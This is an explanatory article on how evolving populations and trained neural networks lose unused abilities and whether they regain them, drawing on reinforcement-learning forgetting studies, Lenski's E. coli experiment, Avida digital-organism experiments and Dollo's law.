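# Specialization traps: how evolved and trained agents lose abilities they no longer use, and whether they regain them

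## What it means for an agent to be trapped by specialization

An agent that learns, or a population that evolves, specializes when it adapts to one niche, meaning one set of conditions and rewards. Specializing usually improves performance in that niche, but the agent can lose skills that the niche does not reward, and sometimes the capacity to regain them or acquire others. A specialization trap is a state in which adaptation to one niche has made it slow or impossible to adapt to another. Biologists study the problem in bacteria and other organisms. Machine-learning researchers study it, mostly separately, in neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

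In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and then move an object. The network controlling the arm could already pick up an object and place it somewhere else, but it could not open a drawer. Early in training the arm never got the drawer open, so it never reached the point where its old skill would have been rewarded. It forgot how to handle the object before it had learned to open the drawer, and it struggled to relearn. A temporary lack of reward was enough for it to lose a skill that the task still required.

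The same researchers ran a four-stage version, in which the network could initially do only the last two stages. After 100,000 training steps, its success on the final stage had fallen to zero, and its learning curve over the whole run was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network that began from scratch. When they added a penalty for departing from the original network's recorded actions, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. So the network could hold both the old and new skills, but ordinary training did nothing to keep the old ones.

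### Three kinds of loss

Forgetting is a fall in performance on a skill the agent once had, as happened with the robot arm. The term describes only current performance, not how hard the skill would be to regain.

Loss of plasticity is a fall in a trained network's ability to learn new things. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) gives the usual test: a network has lost plasticity if further training can no longer improve it as effectively as a freshly initialized network. Losing plasticity is different from losing skills, and an agent could in principle do either without the other. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes networks that stop learning "despite remaining capacity", so a lack of capacity does not fully explain the problem. The counterpart in an evolving population is a loss of evolvability, the capacity to produce useful new variants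 by mutation. Evolvability depends on the mutational neighborhood, the set of all variants reachable from a genome by one or two mutations. If that neighborhood holds few useful variants, the population will adapt slowly no matter how strong the selection is.

An agent can also be trapped by search failure. It learns normally from its experience, but it never tries the better behavior, or every small step toward that behavior lowers its reward. Wołczyk and colleagues describe something close to this in the dungeon game NetHack. One branch of the dungeon is a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, which gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that matters much later. Their agent had some skill at the puzzle but lost it during ordinary training, which favored strategies with quicker rewards. The learning rule worked as designed. Restoring plasticity, for instance by resetting the weights,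 would not obviously help, because a fresh network would face the same short-term incentives.

In practice these losses are hard to tell apart, and one can contribute to another. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that draw each action at random from a bell curve around a preferred one. The width of that curve, which sets how widely the agent explores, had a significant effect on how much plasticity the agent lost. The fact that an agent has stopped improving is therefore poor evidence of which loss it has suffered.

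### How agents change, and what goes unprotected

Evolution requires copying with errors and differences in how well the copies reproduce. Variants whose mutations help them in current conditions leave more descendants, and the rest dwindle. In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* live in flasks where glucose is the only food that the ancestor can use. Each day the experimenters move a hundredth of every population to a fresh flask. A mutation that stops a bacterium from digesting some other sugar typically does no harm there, because that sugar is absent, so selection doesn't remove the mutation. An unrewarded function can still survive if it shares parts with a rewarded one. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes experiments in Avida, a world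 of self-replicating computer programs, where populations lost most unrewarded functions but always kept one whose performance tended to rise with that of the rewarded function.

Gradient training works on a single network. The trainer defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, and computes for every weight which direction of change would reduce it. Each weight then moves a little that way:

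$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The same weights serve many skills, so a step that improves one can disturb another, an effect known as interference. The loss has a term for each example in the batch and no term for anything else. If a skill has no examples in the batch, an update that ruins it looks exactly as good as one that spares it. Unlike a mutation, the update is directed, and the damage is a side effect of that direction.

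Reinforcement learning replaces the correct answers with a reward. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, usually a neural network, and training raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected. Because the agent collects its own data, there is another way for a skill to go unprotected. As the policy changes, the agent encounters different situations, and a skill can vanish from the training data because the agent no longer reaches situations where it is useful.

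With language models, developers often use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the formula. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

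Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, which is a small example of search failure. The full objective also penalizes drifting from a reference model, but this penalty applies to the questions in training and does not specifically protect any skill.

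R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO on reasoning tasks alone, shows how narrowly training can shape a model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its writing stayed limited and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because they compare its general abilities with those of later versions and not with the model they started from. The result is consistent, though, with a reward that gave no incentive to write well.

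Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task or dataset. It can be supervised, where the model learns to imitate supplied answers, or it can use reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model both ways on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The proposed explanation is that supplied answers can move a model arbitrarily far from its starting point, whereas reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers the model already gives with some probability.

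Shenfeld and colleagues go further and propose a law that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's answers, as measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. A quadratic curve in that distance accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in their language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but its correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variance. Distance therefore seems to be a useful but rough predictor of forgetting. On either set of results, the old skills survive as a by-product of the model's answers changing little. The same reweighting also limits what the model can learn, because an answer that it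 practically never gives can practically never earn a reward.

### Loss by trade-off and loss by neglect

*The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) describes biologists' two standard explanations for why an unused ability decays. In antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that helps in the niche damages another ability, so the loss is a trade-off. In mutation accumulation, random damage builds up in an ability that the niche does not use, because selection does not remove it. Both can occur at the same time in the same population.

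Some losses of ability are clear trade-offs. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* describes three single mutations in yeast that each raised fitness under a constant supply of nutrients and lowered it under starvation. Because each mutation caused both effects, disuse cannot explain the loss of fitness under starvation.

The two mechanisms should run at different speeds. Losses by trade-off should appear with the beneficial mutations that cause them, often early, when adaptation is fastest. Losses by neglect should grow roughly linearly with time, at a pace set by the mutation rate. Cooper puts the mutation rate of the ancestor of Lenski's bacteria at about one per thousand genomes per generation, which works out to around two neutral mutations after 2,000 generations and twenty after 20,000. So few mutations would not explain broad early losses.

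Losses caused by selection and by neglect also differ in how repeatable they are. If selection causes the loss, separate populations in the same niche should tend to lose the same abilities, because they tend to pick up similar beneficial mutations. If neglect causes it, the losses should be more or less random, and greater in populations with high mutation rates. Several of Lenski's populations provided a natural test of this, because they acquired faults in DNA repair, which can raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold.

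Cooper and Lenski measured the bacteria's respiration on many foods after 20,000 generations, found rapid losses shared across populations, and concluded that trade-offs were the cause. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured growth instead and concluded that neglect was the main cause. At 20,000 generations, on foods other than glucose, they counted 165 cases of faster growth than the ancestor's and 99 of slower growth. By 50,000 generations, the counts were 119 faster and 167 slower, with the losses concentrated in the high-mutation populations. Populations with ordinary mutation rates still showed more gains than losses. The growth data are the better evidence, because the respiration test showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had plainly improved.

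Trade-offs could still explain some of the losses. All twelve populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, as a trade-off would predict. Leiby and Marx also point out that trade-offs need not be repeatable, because populations may reach the same niche by different mutations, or one mutation may have different side effects in different genomes. A loss shared by all the populations is therefore decent evidence for a trade-off, but finding it in only some of them is only weak evidence against one. Confirming a trade-off requires isolating individual mutations and testing them. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, did this for 80 single mutations in *E. coli* and found trade-offs between foods in 11% of them, and in about 4% of the beneficial ones. Those mutations arose under weak selection, so they may not resemble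 the ones that spread during long adaptation.

The predictions are least precise about reversibility. After a trade-off, a return to the old conditions makes selection work against the responsible mutation at once. How quickly the ability returns depends on what the mutation did. A single altered letter of DNA can change back, but the ribose losses involved deletion of part or all of the relevant genes, which no small mutation can restore. Losses from neglect should be easy to reverse at first and harder later, as separate faults accumulate and each needs its own repair. Leiby and Marx may have observed this process partway through. They reasoned that many mutations had made proteins less stable without destroying them, so cooler conditions might help, and they grew the bacteria at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C. Many of the "lost" functions were still present in damaged form, since growth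 returned in 35 of the 61 cases where it had disappeared in the high-mutation populations, and in 6 of 23 in the others.

Neural networks fit this scheme loosely. Interference resembles a trade-off because the same update that improves the current task damages earlier skills. But the robot arm could keep all four skills once training rehearsed the old ones, so the skills were compatible and the conflict came from how the arm was trained.

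### Measuring how much is left

A test of current performance cannot distinguish a dormant skill from an erased one. For that, someone has to retrain the agent and time it. Psychologists have done this with human memory since Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, under the name of savings:

$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{regain}}}{T_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{regain}}$ is the time the specialist needs to regain the skill, and $T_{\text{fresh}}$ is the time a fresh learner needs to reach the same level. Suppose a fresh learner needs 1,000 training steps. A specialist that relearns in 200 has savings of 0.8, and its skill was mostly dormant. One that needs the full 1,000 has savings of 0, as if the skill had been erased. One that needs 1,500 has savings of −0.5 and is trapped, because its history has left it worse off than a beginner. Time can be measured in training steps or generations because the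 units cancel, so the measure can be used to compare bacteria, digital organisms and neural networks.

The savings figure combines what the agent has kept with how well it still learns. A specialist that has kept half the skill but now learns at half speed needs the same 1,000 steps as a fresh learner, so its savings of 0 would wrongly suggest that it had kept nothing. Timing the same agent on a skill that is new to it would reveal the slower learning. Savings also depend on the retraining method, because an agent that must rediscover a behavior by trial and error may take far longer than one that gets demonstrations. Some agents never recover within the experiment. If a fresh learner needs 1,000 steps and the specialist has still failed after 5,000, we can conclude only that savings are below −4.

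Measured savings depend heavily on what relearning is compared with. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a small language model invented facts, trained it on about 3,000 others until it had partly forgotten the first set, and then retaught them. The control was a set of facts for which the model had seen the same names and answers, but never the link between them. Having once learned the link saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the roughly four updates that an entirely new fact required. A direct comparison with new facts, as in the formula above, would also have included savings from familiarity with the names and answers. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), networks that repeatedly returned to the same tasks needed less retraining each time, so one round of relearning may understate what repeated exposure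 would preserve.

Few studies of specialization measure all of this. Shenfeld and colleagues recorded how far old abilities fell, but did not time their recovery. Leiby and Marx measured growth on foods the bacteria had stopped using, not how many generations a population would need to evolve that growth again. The robot-arm experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues come closer because they include a network trained from scratch. The near-identical learning curves suggest savings of about zero, but they cover all four stages of the task, two of which the arm had never learned.

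## Digital organisms rewarded for a single function

In bacteria, it is hard to tell whether an ability was lost through a trade-off or through neglect, because researchers rarely know which mutation removed it or what else that mutation did. In Avida's world of self-replicating programs, by contrast, an experimenter can trace any surviving program back to its founder one genome at a time, find the exact step at which a function disappeared, and test whether that step raised fitness, lowered it or made no difference.

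### How Avida works

Each digital organism is a program whose genome is a list of instructions, drawn from 26 kinds. A simulated processor executes the list in order, except where an instruction makes it jump or loop. Part of the list is a loop that copies the genome one instruction at a time, and the organism divides in two when the copy is complete. If there is no empty space, the offspring overwrites another organism. Random copying errors can replace, insert or delete an instruction. Fitness here means only how fast an organism reproduces, since faster reproduction leaves more descendants.

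Processor time serves as energy in Avida. Each instruction uses one processor cycle, so an organism can reproduce faster by copying itself in fewer cycles or by obtaining more cycles. It gets extra cycles when it takes in binary numbers from its environment and outputs the correct result for a function that the experimenter has chosen to reward. Avida checks only the output against the inputs, so any sequence of instructions that produces the right answer gets the same reward. The computation also uses cycles, so performing an unrewarded function can slow reproduction.

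The experiments below use nine logic functions. Only one of them, NAND, exists as a ready-made instruction. It compares two bits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build the other eight out of NANDs. The most complex is EQU, short for "equals", which gives 1 wherever the two inputs have the same bit and 0 wherever they differ, so that the inputs 0101 and 0011 give 1001. Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, puts the minimum for EQU at five NANDs and 19 instructions in all. Writing ↑ for NAND, one way to do it is

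$$N = A \uparrow B, \qquad X = (A \uparrow N) \uparrow (B \uparrow N), \qquad \text{EQU} = X \uparrow X$$

Here $N$ is the NAND function and $X$ is XOR, another of the nine, which gives 1 where the inputs differ. Both bracketed terms are versions of a third function, OR-NOT, which gives 1 if one input is 1 or the other is 0. A program that computes EQU this way has therefore computed three other functions before it finishes, and would only need to output them. This may partly explain why, in an earlier experiment that Ostrowski describes, organisms that began with no logic evolved EQU only when simpler functions also earned rewards.

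In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) studied a space of about $10^{141}$ genomes that can produce only 512 phenotypes, one for each possible combination of nine functions. Two organisms that perform the same functions can therefore share most of their code or very little of it.

### Ten generalists and one reward

Ostrowski's main experiment, published with Charles Ofria and Lenski in 2007, had two stages. In the first, separate populations evolved from a handwritten program that could copy itself but perform no logic. All nine functions were rewarded, each at most once per reproductive cycle. Ostrowski then took the most common genome from each of ten populations. These ten generalists could perform six to nine of the functions (7.3 on average), and all performed EQU exactly once per cycle. Their genomes ranged from 59 to 124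 instructions.

In the second stage, each generalist founded ten new populations of 3,600 organisms, for 100 populations in total. Organisms now earned extra cycles only for EQU, but they earned them every time they performed it. The populations evolved for 100,000 updates. An update is the time in which the average organism executes 30 instructions. Mutations occurred at a rate of one per ten replications.

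Fitness rose in every population. Most of the evolved organisms performed EQU tens or hundreds of times per cycle, although outliers can skew the averages. The descendants of one ancestor averaged 292 performances, but about two-thirds of their total came from a single population that reached 1,952. In five of the 100 populations, EQU performance did not increase, so their fitness gains must have come from more efficient code or faster copying.

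The loss of other functions was much less uniform. Only seven populations, from six ancestors, lost every function except EQU. There was also no visible link between losing functions and improving at EQU. Populations from the third ancestor kept more of their old functions than most, yet had the second-highest EQU performance of the ten groups. If losing unused functions had been the main way to improve, those populations should have done worse.

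### Which mutations removed the functions

To separate trade-offs from neglect, Ostrowski took the most common genome at the end of each run and reconstructed its ancestry to find the mutation responsible for the loss of each missing function. The mutation's effect on fitness could then be measured under the EQU-only reward. A loss counted as a trade-off if the mutation was beneficial, and as neglect if it was neutral or harmful. Neutral and even harmful mutations can still spread, either by chance or because they are inherited along with a beneficial mutation in the same genome.

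The trade-off category covers two situations. A mutation might improve EQU by altering instructions that another function also needs, or it might stop the organism from using cycles on a computation that is no longer rewarded. In both cases one mutation raises fitness in the niche and destroys an ability useful outside it, so Ostrowski did not distinguish between them.

Across the ten ancestors, 470 mutations caused lasting losses. Of these, 167 (36%) were beneficial and the other 303 were neutral or harmful, so in absolute terms more functions were lost through disuse than through trade-offs.

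The argument for trade-offs rests on comparing the 470 mutations that removed a function with the 13,718 along the same lines of descent that did not. Of the mutations that removed nothing, 24% were beneficial. If removing a function were unrelated to being beneficial, we would expect about 112 of the 470 loss-causing mutations to be beneficial, but 167 were. Most losses came from neutral or harmful mutations because those were more common. However, 4.9% of beneficial mutations removed a function, compared with 2.8% of neutral and harmful ones.

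This pattern held for eight of the ten ancestors and was statistically significant for seven, but its strength varied widely. Among descendants of the third ancestor, 71% of the loss-causing mutations were beneficial, compared with 37% of the other mutations. Among descendants of the seventh, the figures were 20% and 21%.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Some neutral mutations must fall on instructions that do nothing, while a beneficial mutation has to alter something the program uses. That alone would make beneficial mutations look somewhat more destructive. But when an organism lost a function, regained it and lost it again, Ostrowski counted only the final loss. Early mutations are more often beneficial than late ones, so this probably undercounts trade-offs. Regardless of these biases, Ostrowski observed 167 individual mutations that were beneficial and also eliminated a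 function. The bacterial studies mostly lack such direct evidence.

Ostrowski also repeated the experiment at a mutation rate ten times lower and at one three times higher. In runs of the original length, populations usually lost functions faster at higher mutation rates. That could simply reflect the larger number of mutations, so Ostrowski did a second set of runs, adjusting their length to give each population about the same total number of mutational steps.

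| Mutations per genome per replication | Length of run (updates) | Beneficial mutations causing a loss, per population | Neutral or harmful mutations causing a loss, per population | Beneficial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1.92 | 2.76 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1.67 | 3.03 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 33,000 | 1.38 | 3.20 | 30% |

As the mutation rate rose, the total number of loss-causing mutations barely changed, but neglect accounted for a larger share of them. This is probably because at high mutation rates several beneficial mutations arise at once in competing lineages, or arise in genomes that also carry harmful ones, so fewer of them take over the population. The beneficial share also fell among mutations that caused no loss. At all three rates, beneficial mutations remained overrepresented among the losses in eight of the ten ancestors, though not always the same eight.

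### Shared code as protection

It is less obvious why so many useless functions survived. All ten populations from the first ancestor kept OR, and all ten from the third kept both OR and AND. To test whether 100,000 updates were too few for mutations to destroy these functions, Ostrowski ran ten more populations from the third ancestor, whose descendants had lost the least, and rewarded nothing, not even EQU. All ten lost every function. There had therefore been enough time for OR and AND to disappear, and something about rewarding EQU had protected them. The control does not show which mechanism removed the functions, since dropping a useless computation can also save cycles.

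Ostrowski mapped each ancestor's genome by replacing one instruction at a time with a blank and recording which functions stopped working. In the first ancestor, every instruction that OR needed was also needed for EQU. A mutation that blanked any of these instructions would therefore disable EQU as well as OR, and selection would remove it. Functions such as NAND and XOR had some instructions of their own, and a mutation there could destroy them while leaving EQU intact. Across all the ancestors, functions that shared all their instructions with EQU were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival dropped quickly as the number of separate instructions rose.

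As populations evolved to perform EQU more frequently, they often performed the protected functions more frequently too. One population from the third ancestor ended up performing EQU 208 times per cycle, along with 208 ANDs, 208 ORs and 209 NOTs, even though AND, OR and NOT earned no reward. Someone who measured only performance might have concluded that selection favored all four functions.

The functions protected in this way varied with the ancestor. The second ancestor's descendants tended to keep NOT and OR-NOT instead of OR and AND. All ten generalists had evolved from the same program under the same rewards, but their code performed the functions in different ways. Predicting what a specialist would keep therefore required knowing both which functions were rewarded and how its ancestor's code performed them.

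Rewarding the complex function, EQU, usually preserved the simpler OR, but rewarding OR did not preserve EQU, at least in descendants of the first and third ancestors. In a later set of experiments, Ostrowski used 100 populations for each combination of rewards. When only OR was rewarded, every population from both ancestors lost EQU. The instructions for OR were a subset of those for EQU, so preserving OR left much of EQU's code unprotected by selection. When only EQU was rewarded, 3 of 100 populations from the first ancestor and 2 of 100 from the third lost OR.

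These experiments, published in 2015 as *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, included treatments in which organisms gained cycles for performing one function and lost cycles for performing another. When organisms gained cycles for EQU and lost them for OR, all 200 populations from the two ancestors stopped performing OR, with no detectable decline in EQU performance. New mutations had separated the two functions, whose code initially overlapped completely.

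AND was harder to lose. Even when performing it reduced an organism's cycles, only 47 of 100 populations from the third ancestor lost it. The populations that evolved under this penalty performed EQU 343 times per cycle on average, compared with 261 in populations rewarded for EQU with no penalty on AND. When Ostrowski measured the penalized populations under the plain EQU reward, they were fitter on average than the populations that had evolved under it.

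So the populations rewarded only for EQU did worse on average than they could have, and the useless AND function seems to have been part of the reason. Ostrowski looked at the steps by which the 47 populations had lost AND. Under the plain EQU reward, 33 of those steps would have been harmful, 10 neutral and only 4 beneficial, so a population without the penalty would usually have had to get worse before it could improve. The steps were also unlikely, since 27 of the 47 involved two mutations at once, compared with about 6% of steps in the main experiment. The overlap in code that preserved AND also made the best versions of EQU harder to reach, so the search fell short even though the populations were already specialized on the right task.

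### Lenski's bacteria on glucose

The closest biological counterpart is Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* on glucose. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski attributed the bacteria's losses to trade-offs, but in 2014 Leiby and Marx attributed them mainly to mutations accumulating in unused functions. Neither team could check every mutation as Ostrowski did, so both had to infer the cause from the timing and distribution of the losses.

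*Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) sets out the original case. The test used plates with a different food in each well and a dye that changes as the bacteria respire. Of the 64 foods that gave reliable readings, 9 showed a decline shared across the populations after 2,000 generations and 16 did after 10,000, with no further increase by 20,000. The losses were thus concentrated while the bacteria were adapting fastest, as expected if trade-offs caused them. No population had acquired a high mutation rate by generation 2,000, so mutation rate could not explain the early losses. At generation 20,000, the three populations that had had a high rate for most of the experiment did not have a significantly narrower diet than the others, though a comparison with only three such populations could easily miss a real difference.

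The dye test for respiration was a poor guide to growth. When Leiby and Marx compared the two, they found 156 cases out of 702 in which bacteria respired on a food without growing on it. After they excluded the cases where the two measures contradicted each other outright, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate. The clearest failure involved a population that had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Its respiration on citrate was statistically no different from that of populations that could not use citrate. Leiby and Marx suggest that the evolved bacteria had become generally worse at changing the dye's color, which would produce an apparent decline on many foods in every population and look like a shared trade-off.

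Growth-rate measurements showed a clear link between high mutation rates and slower growth on alternative foods by generation 50,000. Five of the seven high-mutation strains tested grew more slowly than the ancestor, or not at all, on nearly every alternative food. The two exceptions had plausible explanations: one had acquired its high mutation rate late, and the other had adapted to feed on the remains of dead neighbors. Populations with ordinary mutation rates had 80 cases of faster growth and 52 of slower growth. The link to mutation rate resembles the result from the Avida runs of fixed length, in which a higher mutation rate usually meant faster loss of functions.

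Some of the losses were still trade-offs. Cooper isolated bacteria whose only change was the deletion that prevents growth on ribose, and found that they had a small advantage on glucose. That advantage only partly explains the loss. The deletion also arises at an extremely high rate, because of a mobile piece of DNA next to the relevant genes, and it probably spread partly by accompanying other mutations with larger benefits. In most of the populations, mutations also disabled a gene that switches on the machinery for using maltose. Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski report in *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity Despite Relaxed Selection in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* that shutting this machinery down gives a demonstrable advantage when maltose is absent.

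Respiration turned out to be a poor proxy for growth, and the broad early narrowing of the diet was largely an artifact of the test. A high mutation rate, given enough time, does erode unused abilities on a large scale. Cooper, who had co-written the original study, accepted in a 2014 commentary that both trade-offs and accumulated mutations had shaped the populations, and that trade-offs were fewer than previously thought. The share of losses due to each is still unknown, and there is no bacterial equivalent of Ostrowski's 36%.

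It is also unclear how far shared code protects abilities in bacteria. Leiby and Marx used a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism to estimate how much the use of each food overlaps with the use of glucose. Neither this overlap nor the amount of DNA needed only for the other food predicted the changes in growth, whereas the analogy with Avida suggests that growth should have declined most on the foods with the least overlap. This may be partly because the model leaves out the genes that regulate metabolism, where many of the important mutations occurred. Ostrowski's maps, by contrast, came from disabling each instruction in the actual organism, so they captured every dependence that a single change could reveal.

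Grant and colleagues found stronger signs of protection for a different ability. *E. coli* can grow with or without oxygen, but the flasks in Lenski's experiment always contain oxygen, so the bacteria have not used their ability to grow without it. The genes for that ability deteriorated. In the high-mutation populations, genes more active without oxygen had 836 mutations, compared with 333 in those more active with oxygen. The difference was significant even after accounting for the greater total length of the first group. All twelve populations also had mutations in the pair of genes that control the switch between the two modes. Yet in competitions without oxygen, 23 of the 31 evolved samples appeared fitter than the ancestor, and the high-mutation populations did no worse than the rest.

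They propose that the two modes of growth share so much machinery that selection on one maintains the other. They call this buttressing pleiotropy and cite the Avida experiments as a precedent. The explanation is reasonable, but the test does not separate it from others. The bacteria were still competing for glucose at the usual temperature, so general improvements in growth under those conditions could have hidden some decay in the machinery for growing without oxygen. Consistent with this, every sample had a larger advantage over the ancestor with oxygen than without it.

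An unused ability is also exposed to far more mutation in Avida than in the flasks. The average line of descent in Ostrowski's main experiment went through about 142 mutational steps, in organisms whose ancestors had around 100 instructions. One of the high-mutation *E. coli* populations had accumulated 627 single-letter changes by generation 40,000, in a genome with more than 4,000 genes, so most of its genes had none. With so few changes per gene, the bacteria would be expected to lose abilities through neglect far more slowly, and Cooper expects the loss to take much longer still in populations with ordinary mutation rates.

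A population can become trapped even without trade-offs. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* simulates two equally good environments, one more common than the other. Adapting to the common one interfered with adapting to the rare one, even though no mutation that helped in one environment hurt in the other, and this could keep populations in the worse niche. The effect was much stronger when there was little recombination, the mixing of genes between individuals. Neither Lenski's bacteria nor Ostrowski's digital organisms had any recombination, so a lineage that fell behind in one environment could not get the missing mutations from another lineage.

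## Whether a lost function evolves again

Ostrowski's populations were still specialists when the runs ended, so the experiments could not show whether the populations would regain the missing functions if the rewards for those functions returned. A population that regains a function soon after its reward returns is not trapped.

### Dollo's law

In 1893 the paleontologist Louis Dollo wrote that an organism "never returns exactly to a former state", even if its old living conditions return in full. The modern version of Dollo's law is broader and holds that lost structures do not reappear. Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025), in *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution*, trace this version to a 1953 book by G. G. Simpson. Dollo's own wording allows a population to regain a function in a new form. Zimmer (2003), in *Recoil from Dollo's Law*, gives the example of whales, which evolved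 paddles rather than fish fins.

Biologists now mostly take the law to mean that the more mutations accumulate in an unused structure's genes, the less likely evolution is to repair them all. How long a gene stays recoverable is uncertain. Jackman and colleagues cite one estimate of at most 6 million years for a silenced gene, and another of about 8 million, with an outer limit of 16 to 24 million. Tooth enamel in placental mammals fits this reading of the law. According to *Molecular Tooth Decay*, enamel never returned in a lineage whose enamel gene had already decayed.

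These estimates apply only to genes with no other use. Zimmer describes a family tree of limpets and their relatives, built by the biologists Rachel Collin and Roberto Cipriani, in which coiled shells returned at least twice after an absence of 20 to 100 million years. Collin and Cipriani suggest that selection preserved the genes because the larvae had kept their coiled shells. Selection similarly preserved OR in populations rewarded only for EQU. The blog Genes to Genomes reports that at least four yeasts instead regained the ability to feed on the sugar galactose by acquiring the genes from distant relatives, though most of their close relatives never regained it.

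Jackman and colleagues warn that an error in a family tree, or a wrong assumption about its earliest ancestor, can make a trait look regained when no lineage ever lost it. Avida avoids this problem because it records every ancestor.

### EQU after a period of scarcity

Yedid (2007), in *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, followed 100 Avida communities through the loss of EQU, the hardest of the nine logic functions (work also published as Yedid, Ofria and Lenski, 2008). Each community began with one handwritten program that could copy itself but perform no logic functions, and evolved for 100,000 updates. Rewards came from limited resources, and Yedid supplied only those for the two simplest functions. Organisms that used them released by-products that rewarded harder functions, with EQU at the top of the food chain. Yedid then cut the supply a hundredfold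 for 5,000 updates, restored it, and let the communities evolve for another 100,000.

Programs got almost no reward for performing logic functions during the scarcity, so selection favored simple programs that copied themselves quickly. The average number of instructions executed per replication fell from 1,356 to 282. The logic function EQU had evolved in 87 communities but survived in only 8.

Yedid excluded one more community, in which EQU returned but did not last. Of the remaining 78 that had evolved EQU and lost it, 52 (67%) regained it. Another 13 communities had never had EQU before the scarcity, and 3 of them (23%) gained it afterwards. The difference is statistically significant, and it might seem to show that having evolved EQU once makes it easier to evolve again.

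The ancestry records make that explanation doubtful. In 31 of the 52 communities, EQU arose in a lineage that had never had it. In roughly 20 of those 31, the old EQU lineage had died out before the scarcity ended. Only 21 of the 78 communities (27%) regained EQU through a lineage that had once performed it. That figure may understate how often the old lineages could regain EQU, since a rival that evolved it first could have crowded them out.

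The two groups of communities may also have differed before the scarcity. All 100 began with the same program in the same conditions, but chance led them to evolve different code. Whatever helped some of them reach EQU the first time, such as simpler functions that combined easily, could have helped again. Yedid calls this a "deep history" effect but did not find its source. Whether a community regained EQU depended little on how common it had been. Just before the scarcity, an average of 21% of organisms performed EQU in communities that later regained it, and 18% in those that did not. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 communities.

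The handwritten ancestor is a better benchmark because it was a true beginner. It produced EQU in 87 of 100 communities within 100,000 updates. Given the same number of updates after the scarcity, the 78 communities regained it 67% of the time, even though all of them had evolved EQU before. This suggests that savings, the share of a beginner's learning time that a specialist saves when relearning, were negative on average. Recovery times varied widely, though, from a few tens of updates to tens of thousands.

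The comparison is not quite fair, because the ancestor started in an empty world and the survivors of scarcity in a crowded one. Two further experiments suggest that crowding was not the only cause of the difference. In the first, Yedid killed all but four randomly chosen organisms in each community of up to 3,600, without imposing scarcity. In the 27 communities where this eliminated EQU, total EQU output took an average of about 76,000 updates to return to its earlier level. After scarcity, average output had not recovered by 100,000 updates, even among the 52 communities that regained the function. In the second experiment, Yedid moved survivors of both treatments into empty worlds. The survivors of scarcity were initially slower to rebuild functions at every level of the food chain, so adapting to scarcity had reduced their evolvability.

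### Replaying the recovery

The 26 failures could mean that those communities had lost the capacity to evolve EQU, or only that they were unlucky. To find out, Yedid returned to the communities as they were at the end of the scarcity. In each one where the old EQU lineage survived, Yedid took the lineage's most common member, which could no longer perform EQU, and used it to start 20 new runs, each in an otherwise empty world with normal resources.

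| What happened to EQU in the founder's original community | Founders | Replays in which EQU returned |
|---|---|---|
| Returned in the old lineage, which had performed it until the scarcity | 11 | 167 of 220 (76%) |
| Returned in the old lineage, which had lost it before the scarcity | 10 | 129 of 200 (65%) |
| Arose in a lineage that had never had it | 11 | 148 of 220 (67%) |
| Did not return | 13 | 180 of 260 (69%) |

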